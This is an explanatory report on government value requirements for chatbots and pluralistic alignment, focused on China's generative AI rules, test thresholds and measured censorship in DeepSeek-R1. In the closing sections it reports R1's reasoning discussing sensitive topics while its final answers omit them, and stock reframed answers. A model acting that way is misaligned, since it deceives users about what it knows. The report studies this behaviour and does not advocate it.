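# State value requirements for AI models and the representation of minority and dissenting views

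## What pluralistic alignment aims at and how a legal value requirement can limit it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, answer questions about politics, religion and morals. Many of their answers contain value judgements, which some governments now regulate. China requires generative AI to respect "core socialist values". Russia's 2026 AI law offers state support to models that pass a check against "traditional spiritual and moral values", and the United States government buys only models that it regards as truthful and ideologically neutral. Each of these is a value requirement, meaning a state rule that a model must conform to stated values to be released, gain official status or be bought by the government.

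Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment aim to train or design AI models that represent the diverse values and views of the people they serve, and that reflect disagreement among those people instead of averaging it away. A legal value requirement can hinder this aim, have no effect on it or even support it, depending on what the rule contains and which kind of pluralism is meant.

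### Where a chatbot's values come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the several stages in which a model acquires its values. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice that occurs often enough in the data, but it will rarely produce views that are rare there.

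Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples to change how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

The choice of training examples can strongly affect a model's stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through fine-tuning, using 550 questions on 11 topics. When they trained one small Llama model on real users' conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it within the first tenth of the training steps. When they trained the same model on synthetic instructions instead, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only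 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. Later training on human preferences rarely changed these stances. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take the same side, so a model can learn little about values from them. The stances did change when the researchers used preference data they had built so that the preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in the values they expressed.

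Fine-tuning can amplify the majority opinion in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed the lean, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing group to undo a strong one. Smaller models also acquired the lean when they were trained on the first model's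 outputs from tasks that contained no opinion questions.

The last two layers, the system prompt and the filter, lie outside the model's parameters. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which the model receives before the conversation starts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, says the system prompt makes a "substantial difference" to political answers, though it is no guarantee, and notes that business customers can configure the model to reflect their own values. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that a persona in the system prompt, rather than the underlying model, determines the political answer. The filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them.

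Commercial products combine these layers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training that rewards even-handed answers, a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality, and automated classifiers that look for misuse. The training draws on *Claude's Constitution*, a written statement of values by Askell and Carlsmith that, in their words, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A government that wants different answers can therefore push for changes at several points, and some changes last longer than others. Whoever runs a model can rewrite its system prompt or switch off a filter in minutes, whereas a stance from fine-tuning is stored in the model's parameters and is included in every copy.

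### Three forms of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. To see how they differ, suppose a country's people hold three views on compulsory military service. View A is to keep it as it stands, view B is to keep it but let objectors do civilian service, and view C is to abolish it.

Under Overton pluralism, a model's response to a question x must include every reasonable answer, a set called the window and written W(x). The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas a public regards as acceptable at a given time. Asked about conscription, such a model explains each reasonable position and the reasons people give for it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) divides the test into coverage and validity. Coverage is the share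 of people's actual views that the response includes, and validity is the share of views in the response that people actually hold. Measuring validity stops a model from scoring well by inventing positions.

Steerable pluralism means the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. A user who requests the view of a religious pacifist should get the case for C as a pacifist would make it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a changed answer is not enough to show this, because it may be a caricature. The answer has to be compared with evidence of what pacifists think.

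Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each view about as often as a chosen population holds it. If 15 percent of the population want abolition, about 15 percent of the answers should favour it. This is useful to a researcher simulating a survey but less useful to a citizen who asks once and hears one view. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

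The Overton form depends on which answers count as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They also allow that "additional top-down restrictions (e.g., safety) may apply". The definition doesn't specify who may impose these restrictions, or whether 15 percent of a population is a significant swath. A defence ministry could declare abolition a danger to national security and present A and B as the complete window. Governments and their critics disagree about who should have that power.

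The other forms have a similar gap, since somebody must choose which perspectives a user may ask for and which population the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want anyone who claims pluralism to state whose judgments define success. Their survey suggests that this is weakest for Overton pluralism. Of 38 cases in which a study tested one of the three forms against a defined group of people, only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those used a particular country or minority as the reference group. By their count, there is no established measure of which views a given minority considers reasonable.

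### What a value requirement can contain and what it can attach to

A rule about values can forbid a view, for instance by barring models from advocating the abolition of conscription. It can also require a view, for example by making models affirm that military service is a citizen's duty. Or it can forbid developers to build in any view, which leaves the opinions to the user.

Real rules often mix these types. Chinese law mainly requires a view. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a legal duty to align generative AI with values set by the Communist Party. The American order of July 2025 reads as a rule against built-in views. Fortune (2025) reported that it bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI, which brings it closer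 to a rule against one particular view.

How many people a value requirement affects depends on what it is attached to. A condition on public release reaches everyone who uses a lawful service in the country. A condition on official status, such as "sovereign" or "national" model status under the Russian law, works through the benefits of that status, so its force depends on how much developers need them. A condition on government purchases directly binds only what the government buys, but it also reaches the public if the developer finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same model. The developer can keep a separate government version at little cost if a different system prompt satisfies the buyer, but a single version for all customers becomes more attractive if compliance requires retraining.

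The two distinctions are independent. A government could require a view only in the models it buys, or forbid built-in views in every model on the market. A narrow ban that is a condition of releasing any model may well remove more from public discussion than a broad demand that applies only to models the government buys.

### How much a ban costs: an illustration

The effect on distributional pluralism can be calculated. The figures here are invented for illustration. Let 55 percent of the population hold view A on conscription, 30 percent view B and 15 percent view C. A common measure of the gap between a population P and a model's output Q is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences for each answer y and halves the sum:

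TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result is 0 if the model's and the population's shares are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It can be read as the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's.

Suppose the state now forbids C. If the developer keeps A and B in their old proportion, it divides each share by 0.85, which gives about 65 percent for A and 35 percent for B. The model's shares then differ from the population's by roughly 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.15 for C. These differences add up to 0.30, and half of that is 0.15, exactly the share of the population whose view is banned.

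No permitted output can achieve a distance below 0.15. The model's shares and the population's shares each add up to one, so a shortfall on some views means an equal excess on others, and the distance equals the total shortfall. With C at zero, C alone contributes a shortfall of 0.15. The distance grows if A or B also falls below its share in the population. The 65–35 split reaches the minimum, as does any other output with at least 55 percent for A, at least 30 percent for B and nothing for C, including one that gives all of C's share to the majority.

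If the law permits only A, the model falls short by 0.30 on B and 0.15 on C, so the distance rises to 0.45. A model that always declines the question is further from the population than either, because none of its outputs matches a view people hold.

| Illustrative output | A | B | C | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| C forbidden, A and B in proportion | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.15 |
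| C forbidden, its share goes to A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.15 |
| No ban, smaller views understated | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Only A permitted | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Model always declines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The fourth row shows that the measure doesn't distinguish understating a view from omitting it. A model that understates the smaller views gets the same 0.15 as a model that never states C, even though the first model states the abolitionist view in a tenth of its answers. Wu and Bodhwani make this point with a similar example and recommend a separate check for views that have dropped to zero. By contrast, another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the population to the model, becomes infinite as soon as the model gives no weight to an answer that some people hold.

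National figures can also hide a much larger loss for one group. Suppose four in five members of a pacifist religious minority want abolition. Any output without C is then at least 0.80 away from that minority's views, although the distance for the country as a whole is still 0.15.

### What the rules do to the Overton and steerable forms

How much a ban limits Overton pluralism depends on whether it covers only advocating a view or also mentioning it. If the model may still report that some citizens want to abolish conscription, and why, its answer can cover all three views. If it may not, the answer covers only two. An evaluator would put that answer's coverage at two thirds if measuring it against what the population believes, but would find it complete if measuring it against the state's list of acceptable views.

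The requirement harms steering more directly. The model can still speak for the army officer and for the objector who wants civilian service, but a user who asks for the abolitionist's case gets either a refusal or a reframed answer. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or a filter blocks the answer. In a reframed answer, the model presents the official position as fact or leaves out competing accounts. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, while a user who gets a reframed answer can notice the missing view only if they already know it.

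A rule that requires a view can be mild or severe. If A only has to appear in the answer, an Overton answer on conscription already complies, because A is among the reasonable views. If the model has to present A as the correct answer, it can include B and C only as mistakes, so it no longer offers a range of reasonable views, and users can steer it only toward A. How much the rule limits pluralism therefore depends largely on how an authority interprets words such as "uphold" or "respect", and a cautious developer will probably plan for the severe interpretation.

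A rule against built-in views excludes none of the three positions. Setting out A, B and C is an obvious way to comply, and steering raises no difficulty in principle, since the view comes from the user's request. However, the results of Bhatia and colleagues imply that a developer cannot make a model neutral by leaving it alone, because ordinary fine-tuning data already shift its stances. A neutral model may also be a poor guide to what people think. Asked about conscription, it could reply that this is for voters to decide, without describing any of the positions. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites measurements by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which coverage of legitimate viewpoints fell somewhat as political neutrality rose. A distributional model that argues for A in 55 percent of its answers is faithful to the population, but an official could just as well call it biased towards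 A.

### Limits that developers set without any state

Models fall short of pluralism even without government requirements. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on international survey questions, and nearly every base model was closer to the human answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure on which 0 means identical, rose after fine-tuning from 0.36 to 0.52 against American respondents and from 0.33 to 0.51 against Japanese ones. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but few researchers have since tried to make models match a population's answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds many papers that audit the mismatch and few that try to remove it through training.

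The most detailed evidence on developers' own choices comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement was related to gender and race. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

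A developer has to turn such ratings into training data, usually by majority vote. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of training models on the same toxicity ratings. Among these, keeping every rating, including disagreements, lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22 percent more than using a yes-or-no format. On a combined toxicity and emotional-awareness task, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, which scores several sampled answers against one another, cut it by 0.020.

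These results concern toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent minorities better. Some of the gap between the methods may also come from the amount of data, since keeping only unanimous cases discards most of it. The procedure matters for pluralism because when two raters outvote a third, the third judgement is discarded before training begins, and no later instruction to be balanced can recover it. This would fall under what Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, call procedural pluralism, which concerns how developers build a model, rather than behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values it expresses.

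The choice of raters also affects how a model behaves. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were three to four points less toxic than those trained on men's. These differences held across seven model architectures. However, they are modest, and agreement within each group was low, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings can't be taken to represent what conservatives think. The sample also covers only two Western countries and includes too few conservatives and older people.

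## China's rules for generative AI services

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 4 states the value requirement briefly and in general terms. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns this requirement into keyword lists, test questions and pass marks. Officials also test models before the public can use them.

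### Article 4 and the services it covers

Article 4 obliges everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values. The Communist Party set out these twelve values in 2012, and they include patriotism, harmony, democracy, freedom and equality. They give a developer little help in deciding how a chatbot should answer a question about a strike or a banned book, but the rest of the clause is more specific. It prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, or that undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids the promotion of terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity and false, harmful information.

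Article 4 combines a duty to support certain values with a ban on certain content. Readers of the English version can miss how firm the ban is, because the list of prohibited content lacks a verb in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archive copy of an unofficial translation. A copy of the Chinese original, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), has 不得生成, "must not generate", before the list.

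Two other provisions could help minorities. Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region, sex and several other traits, from designing the algorithm to running the service. Article 7 requires them to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

The Measures and their value requirement apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). Companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A historian could therefore lawfully use a less restricted model at a university than at home.

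If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Domestic providers face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Providers that discover illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities.

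### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that it generally covers all generative AI products open to the public, and perhaps some that only businesses use. The article draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, so details may have changed since.

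According to those lawyers, a company usually starts with an older procedure for registering algorithms, which is largely a formality. A public chatbot then needs a separate and much harder filing. The company submits its safety self-assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keyword list and test questions. It also opens test accounts for the CAC's provincial office. If the officials are dissatisfied with the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be central.

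Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the repeated testing, though Zhang's is closer to the text of Article 17. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. This procedure may restrict pluralism more than a published test with a fixed pass mark would, because developers have to guess which answers will end the testing.

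Filings have grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex, put the total at 748 services by the end of 2025. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 by 31 October, with 133 added in September and October. With more than two accepted a day, officials probably can't examine every model at length. But the published totals include only successful filings, so they can't show how many companies gave up or are still revising their models.

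An application that directly calls a filed model needs only to be registered with the local office. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had been registered this way. Each must display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing or registration number. This route lets a small firm launch a product without building its own compliance system, but it also means that many products can rely on one approved model, so a user who tries three different apps may be consulting the same model each time.

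### Who wrote the standard and how binding it is

China published GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), the Chinese original, labels both appendices 资料性 (for information) on its contents page. The limit on bad data sources, the 90 percent qualified rate and the duty to answer most questions are requirements in the main text. The size of the keyword list and question banks and the pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix, as reference methods.

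The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full text of the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and under its scope clause, regulators can use it as a reference. A developer who ignores the standard may therefore fail to get a chatbot approved, even without breaking the law. In *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise similarly described the May 2024 draft as not legally binding but possibly binding in effect.

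Some evidence suggests that officials demand more than the published requirements. Bit Wise cites the technology company NetEase as saying that provincial offices often demand higher scores. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, where the draft required 2,000, and to reach a refusal rate of 97 percent, where the draft required 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a commercial reason to recommend thorough preparation.

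The rules on training data are probably harder to enforce than the rules on output. Officials can check a chatbot's answers through a test account, but they depend on the developer's records to learn what the model was trained on. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, whom Bit Wise also cites, argued that companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it.

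Companies that must meet the standard helped to draft it. The 41 organisations named in the preface include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax, Huawei Cloud and a NetEase subsidiary, as well as universities, China's national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list doesn't show who proposed or opposed each clause. At least one request from industry had limited success. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba called for a more open attitude to training data, with controls on the output instead, but the final text still requires checks on the data before and after collection.

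An earlier version, a technical document of February 2024, told developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. It also required services built on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models. The May 2024 draft dropped both passages, but the attention to political answers remained. CSET had already noted the February document's guidelines for questions about China's political system and history, describing them as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

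### Thirty-one risks

Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. These risks are the standard for assessing training data, human annotators' labels and the model's answers. The political and discrimination risks get the most thorough testing, as these minimum figures from Appendix B show.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
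|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Unmet needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Whole list or bank | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

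The minimums for each risk add up to far less than the totals. The keyword minimums come to 2,500 of the 10,000, so developers choose the subjects of the other 7,500. Developers must update the keywords at least once a week and the question banks at least once a month, which lets them react quickly when a new subject becomes sensitive.

The group on core socialist values repeats the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word and adds a catch-all for anything else that laws and regulations forbid. It doesn't list any of the twelve values themselves, which include freedom and democracy. The duty to uphold values has become a list of things to avoid, presumably because testers can recognise incitement more easily than they can measure support for harmony. On paper, a model can therefore meet the standard without praising the Party.

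### From the data source to the 90 percent rate

Before collecting data, a developer must sample each proposed source. It may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups. After collection, the developer samples the data again and discards any source above the same limit.

The 5 percent rule applies to whole sources, and a source can be an entire internet domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If a developer samples 1,000 pages of a discussion forum and finds that 60 harm the national image, it must leave out the entire forum, including the 940 unobjectionable pages. If it finds only 40, it can use the forum after filtering out the offending pages. The rule could therefore exclude a community's everyday talk along with its political complaints. The loss would be greatest for a language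 with few online sources.

Developers must then filter all the remaining data. Evaluators examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of problems. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 percent must pass. A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers training data in more detail. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that the draft of this standard treats safety as including the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

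Under the Chinese standard, human annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every label used to make the model safer. Ali and colleagues found that people rating the same chatbot answer usually disagreed. The standard's written rules about the listed risks settle much of such disagreement before the annotators begin.

Finally, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 risks, a share known as the qualified rate. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions from the test bank and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for an automated check with keywords and classifiers. The model must reach 90 percent in both. The questions are direct, and as Bit Wise observed of the draft, the tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer.

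The standard measures the model's output before any further processing, so a developer can't reach 90 percent by filtering out bad answers afterwards and has to change how the model itself responds. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety data for this purpose. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The download includes the effects of this fine-tuning but not the filters on the company's own website.

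### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

The main text of the standard requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content. All other questions "shall be answered".

To test this, developers build two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. The must-refuse bank covers the 17 political and discrimination risks. The must-answer bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. It must include at least 20 questions on each topic. Evaluators draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the must-refuse questions and may refuse at most 5 percent of the must-answer questions.

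Many sensitive subjects could go into either the must-answer bank or the refusal bank. A question about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 could be classified as Chinese history or as a question that obviously induces illegal content. The developer writes both banks, and the standard gives no examples of where the boundary lies. Developers of specialised models may leave subjects the model isn't meant to discuss, such as history for a medical chatbot, out of the must-answer bank, but they must then add questions about those subjects to the refusal bank.

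Together, the two tests give developers an incentive to train models to repeat the official account, though this is an inference and no clause states it. An ordinary chatbot that declines a question has produced none of the listed risks, and its refusal counts towards the qualified rate. If the qualified rate were the only test, a cautious developer could train the model to decline anything political. The limit on refusals prevents this for questions about the political system, ethnicity or history. The model has to answer these, and its answers must not harm the national image or undermine national unity. The official account is the safest answer because an examiner is unlikely to find a violation in it.

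The standard thus gives developers a reason to replace refusal with reframing, which is harder for users to notice, but it doesn't require them to reframe. The must-answer test measures only whether the model responds, and an answer that sets out several views passes as long as none of them falls under a listed risk. For example, a model could present a full range of opinions on the retirement age or the teaching of local dialects with little risk to the developer. Finding out how often real models refuse or reframe requires testing them.

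The pass marks apply to a whole bank and not to each subject, so a model can also pass while failing every question on one subject. In a must-answer bank of the minimum size, 20 of the 500 questions concern ethnicity. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4 percent and would pass. Even if evaluators drew only 300 questions at random, it would pass about 19 times in 20. The qualified rate has the same weakness. If 50 of 2,000 test questions concern separatism and national unity, a model that answered all of them unacceptably would lose only 2.5 of the 10 percentage points it can lose and still pass. For any single subject, the officials' own tests probably matter more than the published thresholds.

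Once a service is running, providers must screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. They must also announce that they will suspend service for users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot to argue a forbidden position may therefore lose access to it.

### How much room the rules leave for pluralism

Nine of the 31 risks covered by the tests are forms of discrimination, including discrimination by ethnicity, belief and region of origin. They account for at least 450 test questions, compared with 400 for the political risks. This gives developers good reason to remove slurs and stereotypes about Muslims or Tibetans. The must-answer bank may also help, since it discourages developers from making models that refuse every question about a minority's customs or religion.

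A model's answers can be free of slurs against a minority and still never include its members' views on schooling, language or migration. None of the tests compares the model's answers with the views of any group. The Ethnic Unity Law of 2026 adds further duties in this area.

Evaluators check the requirement for diverse data by counting the sources a developer used for each language and each type of data. They don't look at the range of opinion in those sources, so several state newspapers would count as several sources. A developer that uses foreign data, a category that includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard doesn't set a proportion, and a model trained without foreign data also passes.

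The wording of the political risks limits Overton pluralism. Some of the risks concern advocacy, such as inciting separatism or promoting extremism. A developer could argue that a model may explain why some people want independence without inciting anyone to seek it. But content can harm the national image or undermine social stability without advocating anything, so reporting a view without endorsing it offers little protection under these headings. Even a neutral summary of foreign criticism or an accurate account of a famine might fall under them.

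The same wording makes steerable pluralism hard to achieve for dissenting views. Asking a model for the strongest case for ending one-party rule is close to asking for content the standard forbids, so a developer who wants to pass will have the model refuse. The model can still answer from the perspective of a farmer, a Buddhist or a supporter of lower taxes, as long as the answer avoids the listed risks.

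The standard also requires developers to bring the model's output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This accuracy requirement is harmless for questions such as whether vaccines work, but for disputed historical events it makes majority belief a measure of correctness. This works against distributional pluralism, because a model tuned to mainstream perception would understate minority views or present them as errors. The clause has limited practical force, since for ordinary services evaluators only check that the developer has technical measures to improve accuracy. Gross departures from mainstream perception count as one of the 31 risks only in sensitive services, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information.

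### Additional value duties for AI companions

Since 15 July 2026, further rules have applied to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. Five government departments issued the rules, and much of their content concerns emotional dependence, manipulation and the protection of minors (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

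The rules for AI companion services also extend the value requirement to training data. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the articles in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 8 prohibits output that violates core socialist values, promotes "historical nihilism" or conducts illegal religious activities. Historical nihilism is the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own version. Article 11 requires training data to comply with core socialist values, in addition to being lawful. This duty is binding, whereas the Interim Measures contain no such condition for data and the 5 percent limit on bad sources comes from a recommended standard. Where other laws set no penalty, serious violations can bring an order to stop the service and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars.

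The rules exclude customer service, question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools, so general chatbots are mostly unaffected. But they do cover companions, which appeal to users because they can take on a character, a form of steering. For example, a user can still talk to a virtual grandmother who describes her life in the 1960s, but the provider has to make sure that what the character says about the period is acceptable.

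## How Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions

China's standard gives developers a reason to build models that answer questions about politics and history but keep to the official account. Tests since early 2025 show that Chinese models refuse some of these questions and reframe others, in proportions that vary by company. DeepSeek's newest models still refuse often. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refuse. They often endorse the government's position, though some also criticise the government openly.

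### DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought was visible, so researchers could compare it with the final answer.

In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara made this comparison for 646 sensitive topics (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took the topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have deleted. They used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. As a baseline, they also asked it about 20 unrelated topics, such as global warming and the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

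Outright blocking was rare, with the API returning an error message or nothing for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), the chain of thought discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Legal institutions, politics and history had the highest rates. Technology, the environment and the baseline topics had no such cases.

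The researchers also looked for smaller omissions. They gave R1's chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have given. V3's versions often contained words that R1's answers lacked, including "objective", "data" and "government". For topics about single events, the missing words also included "fact" and "transparency". On broader topics, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. These words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

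These word counts are weaker evidence than the 72 evasive answers. "Innovation" is also ordinary business language, and two models writing up the same notes will choose different words even without political pressure. The similarity between R1's answers and V3's differed significantly from the baseline in only three of the 12 topic groups.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, although three American models had not flagged them as harmful. R1 skipped its chain of thought and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 percent of these cases, and plainly refused in the other 2.7 percent. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

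Those percentages show how R1 censors, not how often, because the collection contains only questions that triggered censorship. To measure how often, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to mass famine around 1960, it censored two thirds of the questions.

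These rates are far higher than those of Qiu and colleagues, partly because the two teams counted different things. A stock answer declaring Taiwan part of China would pass the keyword test because it contains "Taiwan", but Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. They also asked direct questions in English, whereas Qiu and colleagues requested comments in Chinese.

### Restrictions in the weights and in the online service

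The version of R1 that anyone can download also gives these stock answers, so the restriction is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on a filter on DeepSeek's website.

When Naseh and colleagues put the same 10,030 questions to a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen protests. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba apparently put most of its restrictions into the online service, through a filter, a system prompt or both, though outsiders couldn't inspect how it worked. The count of 13 covers only clear refusals, so the downloaded model may have reframed many more answers.

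DeepSeek's own models varied almost as much. V3 censored 13.4 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. DeepSeek also released six smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs, and none censored more than 0.3 percent. R1's restrictions seem to have applied mainly to direct questions, since the researchers saw no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted.

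A further experiment showed that such a restriction takes little training. The researchers added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also began to censor more questions on other sensitive subjects.

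Refusal was easier to teach than reframing. After ten examples of a fixed refusal, the model censored 98.5 percent of the test questions, compared with 82 percent after ten stock answers. This may be one reason refusals were common in early Chinese chatbots, since developers could produce them quickly and with little effort.

### Refusals and errors in nine models

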